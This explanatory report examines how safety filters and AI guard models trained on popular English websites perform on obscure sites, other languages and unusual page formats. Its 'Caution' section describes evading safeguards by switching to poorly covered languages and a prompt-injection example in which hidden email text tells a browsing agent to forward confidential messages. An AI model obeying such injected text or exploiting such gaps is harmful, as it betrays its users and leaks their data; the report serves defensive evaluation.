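# Safety Filters Trained on Popular Websites: How They Perform on Obscure Sites, Other Languages and Unusual Pages

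## Safety filters, popular websites and the long tail

A safety filter labels content harmful or harmless, then blocks, removes or flags whatever it labels harmful. Schools and employers use safety filters to keep pornography and gambling off their networks, social platforms use them to find hate speech, and AI developers use them to check the text that goes into and comes out of their models. Most of these filters learn from examples, most of which are in English and come from popular websites, but the filters are also used on less popular sites and on content in other languages.

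*Web Content Filtering Through Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Vörös, Bergeron and Berlin from the security company Sophos, describes a filter meant to sort web addresses into 30 categories, such as gambling, weapons and education. They trained it on ten million labelled addresses from the traffic of a security vendor's customers. Google.com alone supplied 20% of those addresses, and the ten most common domains together supplied about 44%. In the traffic for which the vendor had no label, the most common domain, at 2%, was wymondhamcollege.org, the site of a school in the east of England, followed by mfa.cloud, a Texas school district and many other small sites. A filter that works from the address alone can learn something from the word "college" but very little from "mfa.cloud", and examples from google.com don't help. Yet small sites are the reason to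 train a filter at all. A hand-made list already has the right answer for google.com, so, as Vörös and colleagues point out, a model that has only memorised the popular sites adds nothing.

### Where filters work

Safety filters control access to websites, screen content on platforms, help developers select text for training AI, and check the inputs and outputs of AI models in use.

A web-access filter sits between a person and a site, often in a company's firewall or a school's network. It usually combines a list of known sites with software that predicts labels for the rest. Many operators buy the list from a labelling service. Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues (2020), in *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits*, compared 13 of these services on more than 4.4 million hostnames. They found that coverage, the share of sites for which a service has any label, right or wrong, ranged from below 1% to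 over 90%. The services also agreed little about the sites they did label.

Moderation filters on platforms handle posts, comments and messages. They delete an item, limit its spread or pass it to a human reviewer. This material is short and full of slang, and often makes sense only to people who know the conversation. Popularity here depends on which languages and communities produce most of the posts, more than on which websites are popular.

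Developers of large language models start from a web crawl, a large automated collection of web pages, and discard much of it before training. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) lists the usual steps: keep the wanted languages, drop pages that contain words from a list, remove duplicates, and keep pages that resemble a reference collection of good text. For the Pile-CC dataset, the reference collection was the text of links that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. This last kind of filter is meant to measure quality rather than detect harm, but it runs in the same pipeline as the harm filters, and a page that fails either kind is removed from the training data.

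Developers often pair a finished AI model with a guard model, a separate classifier that checks inputs and outputs. Guards matter more now that AI agents browse the web for their users, because a page can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed there to make the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. A guard on a browsing agent must also handle different page views, the forms in which software reads a page. These include HTML (the page's source code), Markdown (plain text with light formatting), accessibility trees (the outlines that browsers build for screen readers) and screenshots.

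Evidence about filters in one of these places does not necessarily hold for another, because the inputs differ. A web-access filter may receive only an address, a moderation filter a single sentence, and a guard the whole source code of a page. The consequences of errors differ too. Users can complain about a page that is wrongly blocked, but no user would notice a page that a crawl filter wrongly drops.

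### Scores and thresholds

Most filters are built around a classifier, a model that gives an input a score or a category. To train one, developers collect examples that people (or, increasingly, other models) have labelled harmful or harmless. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until harmful examples tend to get high scores and harmless ones low scores. The classifier has no definition of harm beyond those examples, so it learns whatever distinguishes the two groups. That may be the harmful content itself or something that happens to go with it, such as a language, a layout or a type of address.

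A score does not block anything until an operator picks a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful, and the operator considers two thresholds. (The numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Harmful pages caught | Harmless pages flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.26 |
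| 0.9 | 60 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 60% | 1% | 38% | 0.46 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it is low in both rows because harmful pages are rare. Even a 5% false-positive rate on 9,900 harmless pages produces 495 wrong flags, far more than the 100 harmful pages could produce correct ones. F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is better at the higher threshold here, but a school that most wants to avoid missing harmful pages would choose the lower one and accept more overblocking, the blocking or removal of harmless content.

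Operators can only set a threshold using the labelled data they have. If scores are distributed differently on another kind of page, the same threshold produces different error rates there. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) documents such shifts in classifiers that developers use to select training text. One English-trained classifier, DCLM, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites a median of 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.2, it would pass at least half of the non-English sites and at most half of the English ones. Another classifier, from the Nemotron-CC dataset, scored English sites higher, with medians of 0.49 for English and 0.37 for the rest. These are quality scores, so they do not measure how well a classifier detects harm. They show that a classifier can score unfamiliar material too high as easily as too low, and that operators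 cannot tell in advance which will happen.

An overall figure can hide a shift of this kind. A filter with 90% recall on familiar sites and 40% on unfamiliar ones has an overall recall of 87.5% if 95% of the harmful pages in the test come from familiar sites. To measure recall on unfamiliar sites, testers can use a domain-disjoint split, in which no website appears in both the training set and the test set. In the Sophos work, google.com supplied 33% of an ordinary test set, while no single domain supplied as much as 1% of the domain-disjoint one.

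### The head and the tail

The head is the small number of websites, languages and formats that make up most traffic or most training data. The long tail is the many others, each of them rare.

The best public measurement of how much traffic goes to the most popular sites comes from Google's Chrome browser. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) used anonymous data from several hundred million users who had agreed to share their browsing history. On Windows computers, one site accounted for 17% of all page loads and six sites for 25%. The top 100 sites accounted for just under 40%, the top 10,000 for about 70% and the top million for over 95%. Time was even more concentrated, with half of it spent on seven sites. Page loads on phones were spread a little more widely, and it took ten sites to reach 25%, probably because people watch YouTube or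 Netflix in an app instead of the browser. *The Web unpacked* (2024) later used visit counts from the analytics company SimilarWeb to estimate that 116 domains receive about a third of all web traffic, which fits the Chrome figures reasonably well.

Ruth and colleagues looked for a natural cutoff between head and tail and found none. The curve keeps falling, so any cutoff, such as the top thousand or the top million, is a convention. They also found that popularity is largely national. Over half of the sites that ranked in the top 1,000 in at least one country did not make the top 10,000 in any other. A well-known newspaper or bank in one country may therefore be deep in the tail for a filter built in another.

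Less-linked sites are mostly ordinary. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the domains in a large web crawl into six tiers by how well other sites link to them. The best-linked tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two least-linked tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon, a French roofing contractor and a Zurich city council. These two tiers hold 99% of the domains and 70.5% of the pages with a reasonable amount of text. They are also changing faster. By August 2026, about 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 11.6% in the top tier. If a filter's training examples are a few years old, they include little of this text.

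The long tail accounts for a small share of page loads but most of the web's pages. A web-access filter that works well only on the top 10,000 sites will still correctly handle about 70% of what people open, while a filter that cleans a crawl for AI training works mostly on pages in the tail. Much of the disagreement over how much weak performance in the tail matters comes from this difference.

Researchers and filter makers find popular sites through top-site lists, which are public rankings of up to a million domains. Each list measures popularity differently. Cisco's Umbrella list counts lookups in the internet's address system, the Majestic Million counts links from other sites, and the public version of the Chrome data, known as CrUX, counts page loads but gives only broad rank groups (top 1,000, top 10,000 and so on). Amazon's Alexa list was the usual choice for years, until the company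 closed it. Tranco, which academic researchers introduced in 2019, averages several lists over 30 days, so it changes less from day to day and is harder to manipulate.

The lists also have gaps, in places already short of labelled data. CrUX excludes private browsing and has less data from places where few people use Chrome. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that Chinese pages are abnormally scarce in the Chrome data for the same reason. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) covers 150 countries, 63.3% of the total, because the others had fewer than 10,000 sites on the list. English is also more common among higher-ranked sites. According to W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026), 47.8% of the top million sites use English, compared with 59.8% of the top thousand.

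### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

Other kinds of popularity matter besides traffic. AI developers who do not run their own crawler mostly rely on Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports a crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with about a third of the addresses new to the archive. This is only a small part of the web. When Baack interviewed Common Crawl's staff in 2023, the internal database already held 25 billion known addresses, and the crawl engineer objected to the common belief that the archive contains the whole web.

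Something therefore has to decide which pages get in, and since 2017 that has mainly been a score called harmonic centrality. It measures how close a domain is to all the others when one can travel only along links. For each other domain, one counts the fewest links needed to get from there to the domain in question, takes one divided by that number, and adds up the results:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over all other domains y,

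where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x, and a domain with no path to x adds zero. If three domains link to a site directly and four more reach it in two steps, its score is 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. Google's PageRank gives more weight to a link from an important site. Harmonic centrality treats all linking domains alike, and Common Crawl's staff told Baack that this makes it better at avoiding spam.

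Every page on a domain gets the domain's score. The crawler raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while, then works down the ranking until it has filled its monthly quota. The crawl is therefore more likely to include a domain with a high score, and to include more of its pages. The quota is deliberate. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk.

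Ostendorff, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, simulated crawlers that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. A crawler that took sites in order of harmonic centrality reached roughly half as many top-level domains (address endings such as .com or .ke) as one that took sites at random. It collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as the random crawl, depending on the classifier used to judge them, while a crawler with perfect knowledge of each site would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. "Quality" here means a classifier's prediction of how useful a page is for training a model, so the test is not neutral, but links still look like a poor guide to which pages are worth having.

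The sites with the most pages in Common Crawl also differ from the sites with the most traffic, partly because links don't measure visits. Facebook has blocked the crawler for years, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now do the same. The quota still leaves room for many small sites, which is why the archive includes the rabbit breeder and the roofing contractor.

### Which languages the crawl contains

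English is by far the most common language in Common Crawl. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives a longer list from earlier in the year, on which German (5.98%), Japanese (5.72%) and Chinese (4.99%) follow English. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, are at the bottom with 0.0001% each, or about one page in a million.

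Common Crawl's data leans towards English partly because the web does and partly because its crawler runs from the United States. Baack notes that a site with several language versions tends to serve visitors from there the English one. This matters more for popular sites, which are more often multilingual. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) puts the share of multilingual sites at 15% for the whole web and 33.7% for the million most visited sites on the Tranco list. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content", and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses to crawl.

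*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares how languages are represented in a slightly older crawl, among the world's speakers and among the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site where AI researchers share their data. Each figure is a percentage of the total.

| Language | Common Crawl pages | Speakers | Hugging Face datasets, by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
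| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 57.4 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Relative to their numbers of speakers, German and Japanese are more over-represented in the crawl than English. Each has more than three times its share, while English has a little over twice. In the datasets, however, German falls to 0.3%, and English alone ranks at the top even without the multilingual collections that include it, which make up another 29.8%. The count covers datasets of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to where labelled examples of harm exist, but it suggests that a language can have plenty of web pages and still very little prepared data.

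That distinction matters for the term "low-resource language", which means a language with little digital text or little labelled data for training. A language can have plenty of one and little of the other. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that Persian, with one corpus of nearly 73 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), does not lack text. Its labelled data is plentiful for some tasks but scarce in other areas, including specialist subjects and varieties other than standard Iranian Persian. They propose calling Persian "annotation-scarce" instead. Labels are usually harder to get than text, and a safety filter needs them because a classifier cannot learn what counts as a threat or a slur from raw text alone.

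### Four routes into the training data

Popularity enters a filter's training data by four main routes.

- *Labelling in order of traffic.* When analysts label the most visited domains first, each hour of work covers as much traffic as possible. The labels then pass to every page under those domains and become training data, so the examples pile up on a few large sites.
- *Harmless examples from top lists.* A developer who builds a detector for phishing or malicious pages needs examples of harmless pages too, and a list such as Tranco supplies them at no cost. The classifier can then learn that harmless means "resembles a big, well-kept site", which counts against a small business with an old home page.
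- *Annotation mainly in English.* Developers write their guidelines in English, hire annotators who read it and build on datasets that already exist in it. Other languages often get translated examples or none.
- *New data gathered through an existing filter.* To keep a filter current, its operators often review what it has already flagged and train the next version on the result. Harmful items that the old filter missed never reach a reviewer, so the next version does not learn from them, and a test set built the same way does not count them as misses.

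## Four views on how serious the gap is

People agree that training data favours popular sites and English, but disagree about how much harm follows and where to spend money. Supporters of the exposure view measure harm by how many people encounter it, so they focus on the sites with the most traffic. Supporters of the transfer view expect one broadly trained model to cope with sites and languages for which it had no labelled examples. Those who hold the local view think harms, slang and context differ between communities, so each one needs its own examples, reviewers and tests. Those who hold the caution view see unfamiliar material as a risk in itself, because attackers can choose where to hide. These names are shorthand, and several of the people below hold more than one view.

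### Exposure: count the people who see it

Content on the internet does its harm when people see it, and views are spread very unevenly. One post reaches millions within hours while another sits unread for years. From this premise Facebook (2019), the company now called Meta, explained its main safety metric, prevalence:

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ views of all content

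Facebook estimates how much of what people see should not have been there by labeling a sample of viewed content. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view, which Facebook considers an advantage. The company compares the method to air-quality testing, where regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

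Prevalence captures several failures at once: a filter may miss a post, a reviewer may take too long or decide wrongly, or people may see the post before anyone catches it. Other metrics leave some of these out. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. But that percentage covers only what the company removed, so a filter that missed nearly all the hate speech in some language could still score 97%. Prevalence includes the misses, which is why Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) call it the best answer to the question "How safe is the platform?"

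A team that measures harm this way tends to work first on whatever people view most, because that lowers prevalence fastest. Makers of web-access filters reason similarly when they label the most visited domains first. Vörös and colleagues add two practical reasons for keeping a list of popular sites. Looking up a known site is faster than running a model, and the list prevents what they call "catastrophic false positives". Wrongly blocking Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other questions, disrupts work across a whole organisation, while wrongly blocking a small site inconveniences far fewer people.

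The metric has weaknesses even if one accepts what it sets out to measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16%, or about 15 views in 10,000. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains and organises its reviewers. The estimate therefore depends on who labels the sample. Meta is now starting to use AI in the measurement too, and if its tools read some languages badly, they could miss the same harmful posts as its filters.

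Prevalence also leaves out wrong removals. Meta reports separately that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. That could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes, and because Meta divides by everything posted, the figure does not show what share of its removals were wrong. Facebook first published prevalence figures for hate speech in 2020. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, complained at the time that outsiders still could not tell how many posts users had flagged or whether Facebook had acted on them, NDTV reported. A language with few views also has little effect on a worldwide average, however badly the filter handles it.

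### Transfer: let one model cover everything

There are around 7,000 languages and over a billion websites, so nobody will collect labelled examples of harm for each. Supporters of the transfer view think filters don't need examples from every one. A modern language model first learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text and comes to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, even across languages. If it already represents a threat in Marathi much like a threat in Hindi, labelled Hindi examples can teach it to catch both.

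Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a filter on this idea. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and fed the translations to XLM-R, a model pretrained on all of them. They averaged the model's internal representations into one list of numbers per language, then grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similar those lists were. They trained the filter on only 13 languages with plenty of data, one or two from each cluster, and relied on similarity to cover the rest. In their tests, a Hindi-trained version scored about as well on Assamese and Sindhi as versions trained on those languages. They conclude that developers should build "universal, language-agnostic safety systems" instead of one filter per language.

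Larger companies have similar aims. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, describe a guard model from the chip maker Nvidia that checks text and images in 12 languages. They required it to work reliably in several languages so that one small model could serve customers around the world. They also report consistent results in Vietnamese and Russian, which were not among the 12. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guard for AI agents and includes tests in 133 languages, one of which is Dzongkha, a language almost absent from Common Crawl. Vörös and colleagues found that a large language model fine-tuned on 10,000 web addresses sorted unfamiliar sites better than a smaller model trained on millions of examples.

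The Nvidia team also answers the objection that rules differ from place to place. An operator can write its own policy in ordinary language and give it to the guard along with the content to check, without retraining the guard. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a simpler control, with a strict mode that treats controversial cases as harmful and a loose mode that treats them as harmless. A platform could, for example, ban caste-based abuse in a written policy. But the policy only helps if the model can recognise such abuse, including slurs it may never have seen in training.

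The developers admit to some of these limits. Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for their training data and most of their non-English tests, which they call a best effort while native examples are scarce. Singh and colleagues warn that their guard may block too much from some communities and miss harm in less represented dialects. They tell customers to check how well it works for their own users.

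### Local data: ask the people who speak the language

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which each have about 10 million to 100 million speakers. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) draw on interviews with 69 experts, a survey of 562 frequent social media users and round tables with 39 computer scientists and language specialists. They argue that platforms lack local knowledge at every stage, starting with the rules. Tamil users told them that platforms did not act on caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not list caste among the protected characteristics. More training data would not fix that, because a classifier that learns from decisions made under such a policy learns that caste abuse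 is allowed.

The training examples often differ from what people write. Tamil has a formal written variety and a spoken one, and many people use the spoken one online, sometimes in Latin letters and mixed with English. But much of the available training text comes from government documents and classical literature. Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili popular with young adults, gains new words so quickly that datasets soon go out of date. Tests translated from English have the same problem, because they cover only the harms their English authors thought of. Elswah and colleagues therefore want companies to use examples written by native speakers, design tests with experts from each region and repeat the tests as the language changes. They add that some of the datasets already exist but companies seldom use them.

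*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in research. It reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention, and that the gap was growing. If no failures have been reported in a language, that may only mean nobody has looked for them. Broad categories can also hide gaps. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises earlier reviews, including the one by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, for putting African languages into a general "low-resource" group. The position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* adds that when companies support a new language, the safety work tends to come later and to rely on translated data and fewer human raters.

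Supporters of the local view accept that models transfer some of what they learn, but doubt that it is enough. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* cites a benchmark for African languages in which transfer gave "partial but insufficient protection" and safety categories drawn from Western settings missed culturally specific harms. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on this with a guard for ten South Asian languages, trained partly on examples specific to those cultures. Its developers varied the mix of training data to measure what the cultural examples added. They started from a version of the same small Google model that Nvidia used, so the two projects offer something close to a direct comparison of local and translated data.

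Elswah and colleagues themselves point out drawbacks to local control. TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region, and its moderators told the researchers they often forgot which version applied where. In countries that restrict speech about women's rights or LGBTQ+ people, rules that follow national norms can silence the users who most want to challenge those norms. The researchers thought more highly of JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum that assigns moderators by country and language. But it has only three million users and relies mainly on people, and nobody knows whether its approach would work on a platform a thousand times larger.

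### Caution: assume that someone is looking for the weak spot

A filter's average performance is a poor measure of its security when attackers can choose which kind of input to use. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks in English but only 40% in a rarer language that the AI model behind it also understands (again, invented numbers). An attacker who discovers this will switch to the rarer language and get 60% of attacks through, even if ordinary users hardly ever write in it. Cohere's *Translating Safety*, a policy paper from an AI developer, warns that people can already use prompts in other languages to get around a model's safeguards. Finding such a gap doesn't take technical skill. Some of the Quechua speakers whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed had noticed that platforms often left Quechua posts alone, so they used the language to post things that moderators would have removed in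 Spanish. They were avoiding what they saw as unfair moderation, but someone with worse intentions could do the same.

The stakes are higher for an AI agent that acts on what it reads. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls every webpage that an agent visits "a potential vector for attack". It gives the example of an email with white text, invisible to the user, that tells the agent to forward confidential messages to a stranger. Anthropic scans all untrusted content with classifiers before the model acts on it. It tests its defences with an automated attacker that adapts its methods and gets 100 attempts in each setting. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company wrote that even a 1% success rate for attacks was a meaningful risk. A malicious page with a single visitor can matter a great deal if that visitor is an agent with access to a company's email,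 although such a page barely matters on the exposure view.

Anthropic does not single out obscure sites, however, and its reasoning applies to famous ones too, since an attacker can hide instructions in an advertisement or an embedded document. Treating unknown sites as suspect is justified only if attackers can control them more easily than popular sites and filters work less well on them. The first claim is plausible, because anyone can register a new domain and write every word on it, whereas an outsider usually controls only a comment or an advertisement on a large site. Only tests can show whether the second is true. Distrusting unknown sites would also affect mainly harmless ones, since most sites in the tail belong to people like the rabbit breeder and the roofing contractor.

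### Where the views are compatible

Vörös and colleagues combine two of these views in one product. It uses a list for popular sites and a language model for the rest, because new sites appear faster than analysts can label them. The exposure view does not have to favour English. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha) points out that most social media users live in the Global South, where harmful content is usually in local languages. A platform that calculated prevalence separately for each language would have a measure that supporters of the local view could use.

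The transfer and local views also overlap. Yong and colleagues criticise English-centred research, but they also want more work on how safety training carries over between languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues suggest smaller models for families of related languages in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), an idea similar to Bansal and Mishra's clusters. Industry bodies have begun to accept the case for local testers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites an exercise in Singapore in which over 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

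People who agree that AI models should be tested in more languages can still disagree about what counts as adequate testing. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies voluntarily committed to do this testing. A developer could meet the commitment by translating an English test. Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the commitment but say that a translated test would miss what local users need to know. For instance, a health test translated from English might contain little about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

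### The disputed questions

Seven questions divide the four views, and evidence could settle at least part of each.

1. How much worse do filters perform on websites missing from their training data? A small drop on a domain-disjoint split would support the transfer view, and a large one that persists in the best pretrained models would count against it. The caution view needs something more, namely that harmful pages are commoner or harder to detect on unfamiliar sites. If they are neither, there is little reason to distrust a site for being unknown.

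2. Does safety training in major languages carry over to harms as native speakers express them? Good scores on translated tests are weak evidence. Equal scores on text that native speakers wrote and labelled would be strong evidence for transfer. The local view would gain if a guard with local examples beat a general guard of the same size on such text, and would lose if the local examples added nothing.

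3. Does the verdict change when the content stays the same but the page format changes? If it does, attackers can pick the format that suits them, which favours caution, and the transfer view fails for formats even if it holds for languages. Stable verdicts would favour transfer and remove one reason for caution.

4. What do crawl filters remove, and what do they let through? Prevalence offers little help here, because page views say almost nothing about how a page will affect a model. Supporters of the exposure view could still argue that errors in the tail are unimportant if models turned out the same with or without them. If the filters remove some dialects or communities far more often than others, the local view gains. If a few harmful pages from obscure sites can noticeably change a model, the caution view does.

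5. Who bears the errors? A single total is a fair summary if errors fall on people roughly in proportion to how much they use a service. If the same groups suffer both more missed abuse and more wrong removals, the total hides the problem that supporters of the local view describe.

6. How should testers weight their results? They can weight by views, give each language or site equal weight, or report the worst case. If the same filter wins each time, the exposure, local and caution views recommend the same product and the argument is mostly academic. If a filter that wins by views comes last in the worst-served language, supporters of the exposure view have to defend the weighting itself.

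7. Which remedy prevents the most harm for the money? The candidates include more labels for popular sites, a better general model, local examples and reviewers, and blocking unknown sites by default. More labels for popular sites would be a poor investment if lists already cover nearly all of that traffic, and a general model would be one if it kept failing in the same places as it grew. Local reviewers would need to catch harm that a general model misses. Default blocking would have to stop enough attacks to justify the harmless sites that it shuts out.

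## How filters perform on unfamiliar websites and platforms

A web-access filter may have no label for an unfamiliar site, or it may have the wrong one. Missing labels are easier to count because this doesn't require knowing the correct label. In 2019 Vallina and colleagues collected labels for 4.4 million hostnames from a month of Alexa's popularity rankings and sorted the results by rank. The table shows coverage for five of the labeling services.

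| Service | Top 1,000 | 1,001 to 10,000 | 10,001 to 100,000 | 100,001 to 1 million | Beyond 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGuard | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| McAfee | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Forcepoint | 98% | 95% | 90% | 73% | 48% |
| Bitdefender | 93% | 83% | 73% | 48% | 27% |
| OpenDNS | 78% | 46% | 19% | 9% | 16% |

FortiGuard and McAfee, which rely heavily on automated labelling, covered nearly everything. OpenDNS relied on volunteers, who submitted most of their labels in 2008 and 2009 and seem to have started with the big sites. The last column covers 3.6 million of the 4.4 million hostnames. Even these were popular enough for Alexa to rank, and most of the web's billion or so sites are less popular.

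Forcepoint and Bitdefender may have done better than the table shows. Vallina and colleagues got both companies' labels through VirusTotal, a service that gathers verdicts from many security companies, and suspected that some of its data was old. They were able to check this for another company, Trend Micro, which covered 55% of the top 1,000 sites and 25% of the next 9,000 through VirusTotal, but 98% and 97% when they asked it directly. Coverage can therefore fall steeply in VirusTotal's data when it barely falls in the company's own. Forcepoint also visited and labelled a brand-new test site as soon as the researchers asked about it, so its customers probably met fewer gaps than the 48% implies.

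Low coverage matters less if the sites without labels are harmless. Vallina and colleagues also compiled a list of 3,519 pornography and gambling sites. Forcepoint had some label for 97% of them, compared with 53% of all 4.4 million hostnames, and OpenDNS had one for 88%, compared with 15%. Recall, which counts only labels that identified the site as adult content or gambling, was 98.8% for FortiGuard, 97.6% for McAfee, 94.9% for Forcepoint, 88.0% for OpenDNS and 65.8% for Bitdefender. But the list came from earlier research and government websites, so all of these sites were already known. The filters could perform much worse on gambling sites that no regulator has noticed.

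The survey would be hard to repeat today. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2026) reviewed the same services and found that most offer no free automated access. Cloudflare does, but it limits users to 100 requests a month, so checking 10,000 sites would take about eight years.

### Blogs that inherit a label

The coverage figures include labels for sites that nobody has looked at. About 13% of the hostnames were subdomains, such as example.blogspot.com, and most of those belonged to Blogspot, WordPress or Tumblr. If volunteers had not labelled a blog, OpenDNS gave it the platform's label, which is why its coverage rises again in the last column of the table. At OpenDNS, McAfee and FortiGuard, at least 97% of subdomains had the same label as the parent site.

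Filters usually label a small blog by its host rather than its content. A school that blocks the category "Blogs" therefore blocks a knitting diary along with everything else on Blogspot, but allowing the category may let a pornographic blog through.

Labels from the antivirus company Dr.Web caused a worse problem. Its most common combination of labels was "adult content" with "social network", which appeared on 65% of all the sites it had labelled. Blogspot blogs made up 60% of the sites with this combination. Dr.Web's recall on the list of pornography and gambling sites was 92.4%, but the list contained no harmless sites, so labelling ordinary blogs as adult did not lower its score.

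### The Sophos test on unseen domains

Vörös and colleagues checked their models' labels against the categories that a security vendor's analysts had already given to domains. The models received only a page's address and had to pick one of the 30 categories.

The training addresses came from customers' traffic between 1 July and 19 August 2022. The team built two test sets from traffic between 24 November and 23 December. In the ordinary test, only the address had to be new, so a Google page that first appeared in December counted even though the training set contained many google.com addresses. In the stricter test, a domain-disjoint split, the whole domain had to be new to the traffic. This test contained 110,624 addresses from 43,996 domains.

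| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, domains may overlap | Accuracy, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| eXpose | 3.3 | 92.8% | 30.2% |
| BERTiny | 4.4 | 97.6% | 35.7% |
| BERT (the baseline) | 110 | 97.1% | 38.3% |
| T5 Large | 770 | 97.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6,700 | 98.1% | 44.4% |

Every model lost more than half of its accuracy on unseen domains. A version of BERT designed to detect phishing addresses did a little better (41.6%) when the team trained it on all ten million examples. The team also trained the smaller models on T5's labels for rare sites, but no model got above 47%.

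The models did well on the ordinary test largely because they had memorised domains. All pages on a domain share one label, so a model that has learned to label google.com "search engine" classifies every google.com address correctly without using the rest of the address. This takes little capacity, so BERTiny did as well as models more than a hundred times its size. On unseen domains, where memorisation couldn't help, the larger models did better than BERTiny.

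Part of the drop comes from allowing only one correct category per site. T5 put an Australian neurosurgery practice under "Health and Medicine" where the analyst had chosen "Business", and an Austrian online wine shop under "Shopping" instead of "Alcohol". T5's answers were reasonable but counted as errors. The labels in the ordinary test are just as ambiguous, but there a model can memorize which option the analyst picked.

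People often disagree on such labels too. Vallina and colleagues visited 200 websites and labelled them with OpenDNS's categories. The first two people to label a site disagreed 35.5% of the time, and the final labels matched OpenDNS's for only 71% of the sites. The 46% reached from the address alone is therefore less poor than it looks, since these experts could see the pages.

In other cases, the address was uninformative or misleading. The name lxf.cz does not indicate that the site is a shop, and T5 classified praeyforthegods.com, a video game's website, as religious.

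Accuracy across 30 categories is also a poor measure of how much harmful content a filter catches, because most of the categories are harmless. A school's filter can mistake a shopping centre's site for a shop without doing any harm, but mistaking a gambling site for a computing site, as T5 did with beta.x9zb.live, matters. Recall on harmful sites could be higher than 46%, because many of them use words in their addresses that show what they offer (Vörös and colleagues give the example of weapons shops that use "glock"). It could also be lower if the owners of harmful sites avoid such words.

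### When the filter can read the page

The Sophos models are now old, and they could not open the pages. Bozzolan and colleagues tested five open-weight language models that were current in 2026, from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba. None was specially trained for the task. Each model classified websites first from the address alone, then again with a browser. The table shows the range of accuracy across the five models.

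| Task | Address only | With access to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a government site? (addresses without an ending such as .gov) | 88–93% | 93–95% |
| Which country is it for? (all sites) | 79–84% | 89–96% |
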